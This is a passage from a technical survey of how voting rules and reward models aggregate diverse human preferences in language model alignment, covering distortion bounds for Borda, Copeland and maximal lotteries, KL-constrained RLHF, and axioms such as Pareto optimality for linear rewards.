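| MoPLEx | 71% | 57% | 75% | 76% |

Random guessing among four equally large groups would be right 25% of the time, so EM-DPO learned almost nothing about the groups in UltraFeedback. On Persona, it ordered pairs no better than chance and did worse than a single model. Persona has only pairs, which EM-DPO's developers consider insufficient, so the comparison doesn't show how the method performs with the data it needs.

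MoPLEx's results are much better, but the added responses do not solve the identification problem as neatly as the theory suggests. The proof that longer rankings identify the groups applies to data in which any response, including a generated one, might appear near the top. In the training data, the researchers always placed the generated responses last. No person judged those responses, so their positions can't show which human preferences go together.

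In ablation tests, Li and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. On UltraFeedback, accuracy in ordering pairs fell from 75% to 71% without the generated responses, and to 66% with one ranking model instead of a mixture. This suggests that modelling several groups helped more than lengthening the rankings did.

The test also made the groups easier to find than they would be in practice. For UltraFeedback, the researchers kept only prompts on which the four criteria produced different rankings, and scoring criteria are probably already more distinct than groups of people. For both datasets, the researchers set the number of groups to the true number, which developers with real annotators don't know.

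People may not fall into separate groups at all. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, instead treat each user as a blend of a few prototypes. Each prototype is an ideal point in a space of possible responses, and a user's own ideal point is a weighted average of them:

a_i = w_i1 × p_1 + w_i2 × p_2 + … + w_iK × p_K

Here the p's are the K prototypes and the weights for user i add up to 1. The closer a response is to a_i, the more user i likes it. A few answers from a new user are then enough to estimate the weights, as in Freedman's method.

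Many preference datasets come from annotators who followed a strict rubric, and Chen and colleagues argue that this removes the differences between people. If a method finds only one group in such data, that result may reflect the rubric rather than the population. Developers who want to know whether their users disagree need to ask some annotators for their own preferences and record which answers came from the same person.

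Even a developer who knows the groups perfectly must decide how to balance their interests. In the second version of the worked example, A has the higher average utility, 0.60 to 0.46, but it gives group 2 nothing, while the worse-off group under B gets 0.1. A developer who wants to maximise average welfare would choose A, and one who gives priority to the worst-off group would choose B.

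## How much welfare each rule can lose

A developer who decides to maximise average welfare has to do so without knowing anybody's utilities, because votes show which response an annotator prefers but not how much better the annotator thinks it is. Every voting rule can therefore lose some welfare, and some can lose far more than others.

### A tied vote between unequal responses

The problem can arise with only two responses. Suppose that for 10 of 100 annotators, response a has a utility of 1 and response b has a utility of 0. For the other 90, a has a utility of 0 and b has a utility of 0.044. Everyone answers according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 5, so the 10 choose a 99% of the time and the 90 choose b 55% of the time. Each response gets half the votes, although a has an average utility of 0.10 and b only 0.04.

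If a and b are swapped, so that 10 people love b and 90 mildly prefer a, the vote is again 50–50. A rule that uses only vote shares must choose each response with the same probability in both populations, so in one of them it selects the worse response at least half the time.

This happens because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens for strong preferences. The utility gap is 23 times as large for the 10 as for the 90, but the votes of the 10 are only nine times as far from an even split. Halpern and colleagues show that vote shares can fail to reflect welfare in this way unless the curve that links utilities to votes is a straight line.

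### Distortion without noise

Distortion measures how much welfare a voting rule can lose. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the rule's choice. A rule with a distortion of 2 guarantees at least half of the best achievable average utility. The definition assumes unlimited votes, so it leaves out sampling error.

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 for voters who make no errors. To put everyone on the same scale, theorists often assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1. Even then, the distortion of Copeland's and Borda's rules is unlimited. Suppose A, B and C are each the favourite of a third of the voters, and everybody ranks D second. D beats each of the others by two to one, so Copeland's rule selects it. Borda's rule does too, giving D a score of 0.67 and each of the others 0.44 if the lower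 places are evenly split. But each voter might value their favourite at almost 1 and everything else at almost nothing. A then has an average utility of about 1/3, while D's can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Plurality, which counts only first places, does better. With m candidates, the winner gets at least 1/m of the first places, and each voter who ranks it first values it at 1/m or more. Its average utility is therefore at least 1/m², so its distortion is at most m². No deterministic rule (one that never chooses at random) can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Few voting theorists would recommend plurality, so this result made distortion look like a poor test of voting rules.

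The paradox disappears when voters make errors. In the example, voters have almost no preference between D and the two candidates they do not favour. So if they follow the Plackett-Luce model with β = 5, they rank D above each of those two only about half the time, and A beats D by 66% to 34%.

### The bounds with noise

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang studied annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model, each with their own utilities between 0 and 1. They proved that a maximal lottery has a distortion of at most

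R = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

Alipour and Goyal proved in February 2026 that Copeland's rule and Borda's rule each have a distortion of at most 2R. Neither bound depends on the number of possible responses, which is an advantage for language models because they can write an enormous number of them.

| β | Maximal lotteries (R) | Copeland and Borda (2R) | Older bound for Borda (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
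| 1 | 1.08 | 2.16 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 2.63 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 5.07 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 25.00 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 100.00 |

The last column comes from Gölz and colleagues. Halpern and colleagues still quoted a bound of that order, β², in their June 2026 survey. The newer bound replaces it for careful annotators, but when β is below about 3.8, R² is smaller and so still the better guarantee.

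As a realistic example, Gölz and colleagues consider an annotator who picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. This corresponds to a β of about 4.6, which gives a guarantee of 2.34 for maximal lotteries and 4.69 for Copeland and Borda.

### A tangent and a chord

All of these bounds come from replacing the Bradley-Terry curve with straight lines. Let d be an annotator's utility for x minus their utility for y, and let S(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−βd)) be the chance that they prefer x. The curve is steepest at d = 0, where its slope is β/4. For positive d, it lies below its tangent there, so S(d) is at most 1/2 + (β/4)d. The chord from d = 0 to d = 1 has a smaller slope, g = S(1) − 1/2, and for negative d the curve lies below the extension of this chord, so S(d) is at most 1/2 + g·d.

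Because utilities are never negative and g is smaller than β/4, one formula covers both cases. Averaged over the population, with U for average utility, it is

P(x over y) ≤ 1/2 + (β/4) × U(x) − g × U(y)

If x gets at least half of the votes, the right-hand side must be at least 1/2, so U(y) is at most R = (β/4)/g times U(x). With β = 5, the slopes are 1.25 and 0.493, so R = 2.53. A majority can therefore prefer the worse of two responses, but the better one is at most 2.53 times as good. The tied vote above comes close to this limit.

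A maximal lottery does not lose on average to any response, including the best one, so the bound for maximal lotteries follows from the same inequality with the lottery in place of x.

No rule can guarantee less than R when each annotator makes only one comparison. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues extend the tied vote to many responses. A small minority values one special response at 1 and the others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others slightly. With the right group sizes, every pair ties, so a rule can only guess which response is special. If annotators make several comparisons each, a rule might identify the special response from the pattern in each person's answers. The limit still holds for any rule that chooses a response with probability at most 1/m when it loses to every other response. Copeland's rule, Borda's rule and maximal lotteries all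 meet this condition.

### Why Copeland's bound is twice as large

Let B be the response with the highest average utility and W the one that Copeland's rule selects. Either W beats or ties B, or W beats or ties a third response Y that beats or ties B. Otherwise B would beat W and everything that W beats, so B would have more victories than W.

If W beats B directly, B is at most R times as good as W. If the comparison goes through Y, applying the same argument twice gives a bound of R × R, which is 25 for β = 10. Alipour and Goyal avoid this multiplication by comparing both W and B with Y. In effect, they imagine a response with a utility of 0 for everyone. Let q be the share of votes it would get against Y.

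1. W gets at least half of the votes against Y. The curve's slope is never more than β/4, so W can get at most (β/4) × U(W) more than the worthless response. Therefore q ≥ 1/2 − (β/4) × U(W).
2. B gets at most half of the votes against Y. By the chord, B gets at least g × (U(B) − U(Y)) more than the worthless response. Therefore q ≤ 1/2 − g × (U(B) − U(Y)).
3. Together, these two limits on q give U(B) − U(Y) ≤ R × U(W).
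4. Since W does at least as well as Y in their own contest, U(Y) ≤ R × U(W).

Adding the last two lines gives U(B) ≤ 2R × U(W).

The proof for Borda's rule is almost the same, with the average of all the other responses in place of Y. The Borda winner scores at least as well as B against these responses, which gives the third line. Its score is also at least average, which gives the fourth. This is why the two rules have the same guarantee despite their different approaches.

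### A cycle that loses most of the welfare

For large β, the bound for Copeland's rule is almost as low as it could be. Alipour and Goyal show this with three groups whose preferences form a cycle. The following version has β = 20:

| | Share | Utility of B | Utility of Y | Utility of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30% | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 28% | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Group 3 | 42% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
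| Average | | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.035 |

W beats Y with 51% of the votes because groups 2 and 3 both find W very slightly better. Y beats B with 50.5%. B beats W with 69%, but Copeland's rule counts this the same as the two narrow victories. Each response has one victory, so W wins if the tie-breaking order favours it. B is 15 times as good as W, while the upper bound on this ratio is 20. When β is large, other group sizes and utilities can bring the loss as close to β as desired.

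A maximal lottery would choose Y 92% of the time, B 6% and W 2%. Its average utility is 0.31, so it loses a factor of 1.7 in welfare.

Borda's rule selects B, the best response, if every pair appears equally often in the data. But if almost all the comparisons involve Y, each response's score depends mainly on its result against Y. W gets 51% against Y and B gets 49.5%, so W has the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues use nearly the same three groups to prove that Borda's distortion can also come close to β.

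This affects rankings of language models as well as their training. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, ranks the models by fitting one Bradley-Terry score to each. By the Borda theorem, the top model has the best average result against its opponents, but another model could be up to about β times as useful to the average user.

These bounds do not settle the dispute between Borda and Copeland. In a different theory, voters and candidates are points in a space, and a voter's dissatisfaction is the distance to the winner. Copeland has a considerably better guarantee than Borda there. But the theory also implies that if one person likes both x and y, anyone else who likes x must be fairly close to y, which need not be true of chatbot users.

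### Rules that count first places

Plurality loses its advantage once voters make errors, because similar responses split the vote. Suppose a model generates 100 responses, of which 99 are equally good versions of one answer. With β = 5, let 98% of annotators value those 99 at 1 and the remaining response at 0, while the other 2% have the opposite preferences. The odd response gets 1.2% of the first places, and each of the others gets 1.0%. Plurality therefore selects a response with an average utility of 0.02, when any of the others would have given 0.98, or 49 times as much. Copeland's rule and Borda's would both rank the odd response last. Alipour and Goyal prove that plurality's distortion can grow exponentially with β until it reaches a limit set by the number of responses, m. In their examples, that limit is roughly m/2.

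Random dictatorship, which picks a randomly chosen annotator's favourite response, can reduce average utility by a factor of almost m compared with the best response, even when annotators make hardly any errors. Suppose everybody values response B at 0.9, and each of ten equal groups has its own favourite, which it values at 1 and everyone else values at 0. A random annotator's favourite then gives an average utility of 0.1, while B would give 0.9. The proportional methods described earlier, which aim to give each group's favourite its share of the answers, may lose welfare in the same way.

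Using last places as well helps only partly. Under Plurality Veto, each voter gives a token to their favourite candidate. The voters then take turns removing a token from the candidate they like least among those that still have one. Alipour and Goyal prove that the rule's distortion can reach β × ln(m)/6 for a wide range of β. This exceeds the guarantee for Copeland and Borda only when there are more than about 400 candidates. Few elections have that many, but a language model can have far more possible answers.

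### The price of never choosing at random

Some other deterministic rule might come closer to R than Copeland and Borda do. Alipour and Goyal prove a limit on how close a deterministic rule can come if it depends only on rounded majority margins, for instance margins rounded to the nearest percentage point. Copeland's rule is one such rule because it rounds every majority, however small, to a win.

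The proof uses a cycle of three responses in which all three majorities are the same size after rounding, so only the names of the responses differ in the rounded votes. Whichever response the rule selects, W, is the worst one for some population that fits those votes. With majorities of 51%, two groups with roughly 6% and 4% of the votes value another response, B, at nearly 1, and everyone else values W at about 0.16/β. This makes B about 0.6 × β times as good as W. As the majorities narrow, the factor approaches 5/8 × β.

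For large β, this is a quarter more than the β/2 that maximal lotteries guarantee. In the same cycle, a maximal lottery would pick each response a third of the time and lose less than a factor of two in welfare. The result holds at any fixed level of rounding once β is large enough. Nobody yet knows the lowest distortion a deterministic rule can achieve without rounding.

### What a KL constraint changes

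The bounds so far apply when developers can choose any response. With a KL constraint, the best response may be out of reach, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, as noted earlier. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example, shown here in a version with β = 10:

| | Share | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
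| Minority | 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

Suppose c occurs 25,000 times as often as a or b in the comparison data. Nearly all comparisons involving a or b are then against c. In a million such comparisons, a would win about 223 and b about 245. The majority almost never chooses either over c, so a few votes from the tiny minority are enough to put b ahead of a. The reward model therefore ranks c first, b second and a last, although 73% of people prefer a to b.

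Without a KL constraint, this mistake does no harm, because policy training selects c. But suppose the reference model writes a and b equally often and c almost never. A KL limit of ln 2 lets developers move almost all the probability to either a or b, but it keeps c rare. RLHF then favours b, although a would be 500 times as good. If the minority is just large enough to put b ahead, welfare falls by a factor of about 9 for β = 5, 640 for β = 10 and 63,000 for β = 15.

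NLHF avoids this error because both players in its game must respect the constraint. One permitted opponent almost always writes a, and a policy that mostly wrote b would lose to it. The earlier proof still works because the trained policy does not lose to the best permitted policy, so the distortion is again at most R. The bound holds no matter which responses the developers compared most often, as long as every pair appears. It also applies to other ways of limiting drift if any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted.

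Developers usually apply a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit. The guarantee then compares the trained policy with the best one that is no further from the reference model. A heavy penalty leaves few policies to compare, so low distortion doesn't mean users are well served. A method that left the reference model unchanged would have a distortion of 1, the best possible value.

The example depends on comparison data that look nothing like the reference model's own output. Oko and colleagues show that the loss from clipped RLHF grows with β times the size of this mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. Under a KL constraint, even a reward model that ranks every response correctly may not be enough, because the policy also depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes that two reward functions can rank all responses in the same order and still lead to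 different policies.

### Annotators with different error rates

The bounds assume that β is the same for everyone, and Brodkey and colleagues state this explicitly as a condition of their own welfare guarantee. This assumption is strong because votes depend only on β multiplied by the difference in utility. Someone with β = 10 and a difference of 0.1 votes exactly like someone with β = 1 and a difference of 1, so careful people appear to have stronger preferences than they do.

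Suppose 10% of annotators are careless, with β = 1, and value a at 1 and b at 0. The other 90% are careful, with β = 10, and value a at 0 and b at 0.01. The vote is almost exactly tied, but a is about 11 times as good on average. If everybody had β = 10, the better response in a tie could be at most 5 times as good, and if everybody had β = 1, at most 1.08 times. A mixed population can therefore lose more welfare than either kind of annotator alone, so the table's guarantee for an average β may not hold for developers who recruit both experts and hurried crowd workers.

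### Where utility starts and stops

Limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 also limits how much one person's needs can count. In the college admissions example, before the voting starts, the limit removes part of what a poorer student has at stake.

Distortion also depends on where zero utility is set. Alipour and Goyal acknowledge that annotators in their model compare differences in utility, while distortion is a ratio. Suppose everyone values a at 0.05 and b at 0.01. With β = 5, 45% of the votes go to b, although a is five times as good. If the utilities were 0.95 and 0.91, the votes would be the same, but a would be only 4% better. A large distortion can mean that the rule selected something terrible, or just that every response was close to worthless. For a chatbot, it is also unclear what zero stands for, since a dangerous answer may be worse than no answer.

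*The Sign Estimator* defends using total utility with a version of Harsanyi's theorem that treats all users alike. But the theorem concerns utilities that describe how people choose between gambles, and the paper acknowledges that its own utilities describe fixed outcomes. In the Bradley-Terry model, utilities come from how consistently people choose one response over another, and it takes a further argument to show that these are the quantities Harsanyi's theorem adds up.

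### Who bears the loss

Distortion measures only average welfare, so a rule with a perfect distortion of 1 can still leave a large minority with nothing. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* therefore traces how the total loss arises between individual participants or groups. GLHF's guarantees for named groups are a partial remedy.

### Typical losses and extra information

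Worst cases need carefully balanced groups, so ordinary losses may be much smaller. The better bound that Brodkey and colleagues prove for groups with similar tastes shows how much agreement helps. Let F be the average utility if everyone could have their own favourite response, and V the average utility from the best single policy. A policy that no other permitted policy beats on average then achieves at least

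V − (R − 1) × (F − V)

With β = 5, V = 0.80 and F = 0.85, this is 0.72, so the distortion is at most 1.11 instead of 2.53. Developers cannot calculate this number from votes alone, because it depends on the utilities, but they could estimate it from a sample of ratings.

Real datasets are also finite, so the estimated vote shares contain some error. This error shrinks as developers add annotators, but the bounds on it become very weak if some responses rarely appear in comparisons, and most of a language model's possible responses never appear.

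The lower limit R applies to rules that use only which response each person chose, but developers can also collect other data, such as how long each choice took. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that, under its model of decision-making, response times make it possible to recover the population's average preference, even when annotators are anonymous and have different tastes. In this model, a person accumulates evidence for one response or the other until it reaches a boundary, which usually happens sooner when the preference is strong. The method estimates the boundary from the same data but assumes that all annotators share it, so somebody who answers slowly out of caution could look like somebody with a weak preference.

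## Whether a trained reward model keeps the rule's guarantees

The theorems about Borda's and Copeland's rules assume a reward model can give each response any score. A real reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates all its scores from one set of parameters. Changing the parameters to raise one response's score changes other scores too. As a result, the model can violate even Pareto optimality, the requirement that a ranks above b if everyone prefers a to b.

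Halpern and colleagues accept that annotators rarely agree perfectly. They still think the requirement is worth studying, because a method that violates it ignores the strongest possible sign of agreement and does worse than every standard voting rule.

### Linear social choice

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Luise Ge and six colleagues study the simplest reward model with shared parameters. Each response is a list of d numbers, called its feature vector x. The reward is the dot product of x with a list of weights θ:

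r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

The features might be a language model's embedding, the numbers it computes just before its final layer. Training then adjusts the weights but not the features. Each annotator also has their own list of weights and ranks the responses by the resulting scores. The developers see the rankings but not these weights, and they have to find one θ for everybody.

Ge and colleagues call this setting linear social choice. It differs from an ordinary election because many rankings are impossible. If three answers differ only in length, for example, a linear reward can rank them from shortest to longest or from longest to shortest, but it can't put the medium-length answer first.

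### A unanimous preference reversed

The following example has 100 annotators and four responses with two features, detail and warmth. For 70 annotators, a point of warmth is worth two points of detail. The other 30 want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 70 | Value to the 30 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 26 | −10 | 1.22 |
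| B | 7 | 0 | 7 | −7 | 0.60 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 5 | −1 | 0.18 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0.13 |

Every annotator prefers D to C. The developers know each annotator's full ranking and fit a linear reward with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The best-fitting weights are 0.086 for detail and 0.045 for warmth, which give C a higher reward than D. Policy training with a KL penalty of τ = 0.01 then multiplies the ratio of C's probability to D's by nearly 60.

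The reward must weight warmth more heavily than detail to rank D above C. But the annotators split 70 to 30 on each of the other five pairs, and the penalty for such a pair is lowest when the scores differ by about 0.85. B has a lot of detail and no warmth, so a heavier weight on warmth would make B's lead over C and D much too small. C and D have similar features, so ranking them in the wrong order adds little to the total penalty.

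As Halpern and colleagues describe the problem, the scores in each comparison should put the preferred response higher and differ by the right amount. With unrestricted scores, the fitted scores would follow the Borda order, which is A, B, D, C. With shared weights, getting the gaps right on five pairs conflicts with getting the order right on the sixth.

Pairwise majority consistency also fails in this example. The majority preferences form the ranking A, B, D, C, which a linear reward with weights of 1 and 2 would reproduce.

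Ge and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every convex loss that is lower for some correctly ordered pair than for a tie and never falls as the error grows. These include the Bradley-Terry, hinge and exponential losses. The theorem doesn't establish that every dataset causes a violation, or how often real ones do, but it applies even when developers have complete rankings and compare every pair equally often.

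Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report that one weight vector in the published proof is wrong but that correcting it establishes the result. The proof places a response c at (0, 0) and a near-copy c′ at (−ε, δε), where ε is small and δ is between 0 and 1. Both groups are supposed to prefer c′, but the larger group's weights of (1, 1) give c′ a score of −(1 − δ)ε, below c's score of 0. Weights of (1, 2/δ) give c′ a score of ε and produce the intended ranking. The fitted reward depends only on the rankings, so the rest of the argument still works.

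### A limited budget

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) attribute the failure to a limit on the length of the reward model's weight vector. They isolate the effect with an example that has a single annotator and requires this length to be 1. The annotator's own weights are (0.5, 1), and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the true order is a, c, b.

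In two of the three comparisons, a over b and a over c, the options differ by a lot, and almost entirely in the first feature. The fit therefore puts nearly all of its allowed weight on that feature, with weights of about (0.998, 0.055). This gives c a score of −0.09 and puts it below b, even though everyone agrees on all three comparisons.

Standard training does not fix the length of the weight vector, but disagreement has a similar effect. If some people prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, training heavily penalizes a large reward gap in either direction. The weights then have to stay small, and comparisons that are long or point in common directions influence them most.

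### Majority verdicts are not enough

Relabelling each pair with the majority's preference solves half of the problem. When scores are unrestricted, this change turns Borda's rule into Copeland's. Ge and colleagues prove that it restores pairwise majority consistency whenever a linear reward can produce the majority's ranking. In the example with detail and warmth, every relabelled pair would match the ranking A, B, D, C, and the fitted reward would recover that ranking.

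Pareto optimality can also fail for methods that don't minimise a loss. Ge and colleagues prove that, in the linear model, no rule that uses only the majority's choice between each pair of options can guarantee it. This is surprising because Copeland's rule uses only those choices and always satisfies Pareto optimality in an ordinary election.

The proof uses five annotators, four features and nine responses. Four of the responses each have a value of 1 on one feature and 0 on the others. Another four have −1 in place of the 1. The ninth has 0.2 on every feature, and it beats every other response by majority.

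No linear rule can put the all-rounder first, whatever its weights. The all-rounder's score is a fifth of the sum of the weights, so it is at most 0.8 times the size of the largest weight. One of the other eight responses scores exactly the size of the largest weight, so it ranks above the all-rounder.

In the proof, every annotator ranks one specialist first and the all-rounder second. For each specialist, Ge and colleagues construct a population in which nobody ranks it first, so everybody prefers the all-rounder to it. The majority verdicts are the same in all of these populations, so whichever specialist the rule puts above the all-rounder, the verdicts could have come from a population that unanimously prefers the all-rounder. Putting any of the four responses with a −1 above the all-rounder is worse still, because everyone in every population ranks those responses below it.

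### Leximax Copeland

A rule that also knows which preferences are unanimous can avoid this trap. Ge and colleagues propose one called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality:

1. List every pair on which all annotators agree. The final ranking has to respect all of these preferences.
2. Calculate each response's Copeland score.
3. For first place, try the responses in order of their Copeland scores. Choose the first one that some weight vector can put on top while respecting the list.
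4. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then third place, and so on.

In the example with detail and warmth, the rule returns A, B, D, C. With the nine responses, the rule tries the all-rounder first, but no weights can put it on top, so the rule moves on to the specialists. It skips any specialist that nobody ranks first.

Each check is a linear program that tests whether some weights θ satisfy θ·(x_a − x_b) ≥ 1 for every pair in which a must rank above b. A single program is quick to solve, but m responses can require m(m + 1)/2 of them, which is 55 for ten responses and about two million for 2,000.

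The rule has four guarantees:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers a to b, a ranks above b.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority preferences form a ranking that a linear reward can produce, the rule returns it.
- **Majority consistency:** a response that more than half of the annotators rank first comes first.
- **Winner monotonicity:** if the winner moves up in somebody's ranking, it still wins.

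All four depend on the assumption that each annotator's own ranking is linear in the features. Under that assumption, at least one linear ranking respects every unanimous preference, because any annotator's own ranking does. Without it, there may be none. For example, if three answers differ only in length and everybody likes the medium one best, no feature weights can match that preference. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule then returns nothing, and that developers cannot test the assumption without collecting complete rankings.

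The rule needs only majority verdicts and unanimous preferences, not complete rankings, and Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from samples. Unanimity is hard to establish that way. If 80% of people prefer a to b, three randomly chosen people will all prefer a about half the time. The rule would then treat ranking a above b as a strict requirement, and if different people judge different pairs, several such requirements could contradict one another.

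The guarantees also don't cover responses that nobody ranked. Many weight vectors can produce the same ranking of the listed responses but rank a new one differently. In the example, weights of 1 for detail and 1.5 for warmth also rank the four responses A, B, D, C. If the language model writes a new response with no detail and a warmth of 2.6, these weights give it 3.9 and C 4.0, even though all 100 annotators would prefer the new response to C.

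Leximax Copeland also fails separability, which requires that if two groups of annotators produce the same collective ranking, pooling them produces it too. Ge and colleagues give an example in which a group of five annotators and a group of three produce the same ranking, with *a* first, but all eight together rank *b* first. The ordinary Copeland rule also fails separability.

A linear version of Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements from those the reward model can produce, satisfies separability and pairwise majority consistency. But unlike the ordinary rule, it can reverse a unanimous preference, and forcing it to respect unanimity makes it lose separability. Properties that hold together in an ordinary election must therefore be proved again when the reward model rules out some rankings.

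### More flexible reward models

Replacing a linear reward model with a more flexible one does not necessarily restore these guarantees. Hollender and Kraiczy assume that each annotator's reward is linear in the features but let the learned reward be a polynomial. They prove that for any fixed degree, Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency can both still fail under losses such as Bradley-Terry, even with two features and three annotators.

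They also prove that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, when training keeps the size of the parameters within a suitable bound. The networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

Both proofs construct a dataset on which a model of a given size fails. They first find the best scores for a set of responses in which two are identical. They then arrange the features so that the best model of that size must slope the wrong way at the identical pair. Moving the two responses slightly apart creates a unanimous preference for one of them, but the model scores the other higher.

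The datasets have to grow with the model. For polynomials, the construction uses 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For networks, it uses 27 responses for a width of 2 and about 1.5 million for a width of 100. So the theorems show that no model size keeps the guarantees on every dataset, but a larger model may still help on a given one. A model flexible enough to give each response in the data any score would follow the Borda order and respect unanimity on those responses.

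Hollender and Kraiczy apply their results mainly to training guided by written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, and treat each principle as a voter. A few principles are much more likely than hundreds of people to all favor the same response. A Pareto violation then means that a response can get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

### Balanced comparisons

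Changing the data works better in theory than enlarging the model. In a linear model, a comparison between responses a and b matters only through the difference between their feature vectors. The direction of this difference determines who prefers which response, and its length determines how strongly the pair affects the fit.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length. The loss must also meet mild conditions, which the Bradley-Terry loss does, and at least two annotators must have weights that point in different directions. The guarantee covers every pair of responses, including pairs nobody compared, so it also solves the problem with the new response in the previous example.

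The proof relies on symmetry. If the data are perfectly balanced and the length of θ is fixed, an annotator's contribution to the loss depends only on the angle between θ and that annotator's weights. Suppose θ gets a unanimous preference wrong. Tilting it towards the direction that everybody prefers, without changing its length, brings it closer to every annotator's weights. The loss falls for all of them, so the original θ was not the best fit.

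For the Bradley-Terry loss, the same symmetry makes the fitted weights point in the same direction as the average of the annotators' weights, with each annotator's weights first scaled to length 1. In the example, the scaled weights are (0.45, 0.89) for the 70 and (−1, 0) for the 30, so the average is (0.01, 0.63). The reward therefore depends almost entirely on warmth, and D now ranks above C.

However, C also ranks above B, although 70 of the 100 annotators prefer B. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, for strictly convex losses, balanced data does not restore pairwise majority consistency. They also question whether developers should want it here, which is a form of the old dispute between compromise and majority rule. With two groups, majority consistency would require the reward to copy the larger group's weights exactly and to switch completely when that group's share falls below half,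 whereas an average changes gradually.

Balanced directions are not enough if the difference vectors vary in length. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample with two groups, and they completed its proof with GPT-6. Developers can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference vector by its length before calculating the loss. To even out the directions, they may have to reweight comparisons or collect new ones, in an embedding space that can have hundreds of dimensions. The theorem assumes perfectly even coverage of directions, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would come close enough.

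Whether a set of comparisons is balanced also depends on how the developers measure the features. If they recorded warmth on a scale with a tenth of the range, balanced comparisons would give detail a negative weight and put B above A. D would still rank above C, as everyone prefers, but the compromise between the groups would be different.

### A correction for each response

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given and ask how far a linear reward is from meeting the requirements. They add a separate correction ε to each response's score:

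r(a) = θ·x_a + ε_a

Large enough corrections can produce any ranking. The first method keeps each weight between −1 and 1 and finds the smallest total correction that makes every majority preference hold by at least a chosen margin η. If the majority preferences form cycles, it orders the responses by how many majority contests they lose and drops the preferences that contradict this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, because the response everyone prefers always loses fewer contests than the other.

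The corrected scores satisfy Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency for any set of rankings, including rankings that no linear reward can produce. Calculating them takes one linear program, whereas leximax Copeland may need millions. If the total correction is zero, a linear reward meets the requirements without correction. A positive total may mean only that the developers chose too large a margin.

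But each correction applies to only one response on the list. A new response has no correction, so developers can deploy only the linear part, which can still violate every condition the corrected scores satisfy. The second method therefore also penalizes the linear part for each majority preference it misses, in proportion to how far it falls short of the margin, and a parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes the corrections larger and reduces violations, but does not eliminate them all. Because the method learns from majority preferences, the impossibility theorem of Ge and colleagues is still an obstacle for the linear part.

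The main test used data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 of these votes, converted each of the 2,000 statements into 768 features, and counted the majority preferences that the linear part reversed. The second method reversed 1.39% of them, while a linear Bradley-Terry reward reversed 17.51%. They report this as a 16.12% reduction, which is the difference in percentage points. The relative reduction is 92%.

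The advantage was much smaller when they compressed the statements into fewer features:

| Features | All reversals, new method | All reversals, Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed, new method | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.5% | 25.7% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| 250 | 20.6% | 23.9% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| 500 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| 768 | 1.4% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

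With 150 to 500 features, Bradley-Terry reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the new method. One likely reason is that the new method, like Copeland's rule, gives a 5-to-0 vote no more weight than a 3-to-2 vote. Many of the extra preferences that Bradley-Terry reversed may therefore have had only narrow majorities, and a supporter of Borda's rule would not always count those reversals as mistakes.

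The figure of 1.39% is also weak evidence about new responses, because the researchers report reversals on the same rankings they used for fitting. The model had nearly enough freedom to memorise those rankings. Each ranking of four statements contains three neighbouring pairs, so 500 rankings impose about 1,500 separate requirements. Thomas Cover showed that a linear model with 768 weights has a 50% chance of satisfying 1,536 random requirements.

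In further tests on simulated rankings, the second method made the fewest reversals, and its advantage grew as the voters became more divided. With six responses and five features, neither new method made any reversals. This follows from a general result in the paper that a linear reward with d features can produce every ranking of up to d + 1 responses, unless the feature vectors line up in some special way.

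### Full neural reward models

That result has mixed implications for large reward models. An embedding with several thousand features has enough freedom to rank the few responses to one prompt in any order. But the same weights have to serve every prompt in the training data, so with a very large number of comparisons, fitting some better again means fitting others worse.

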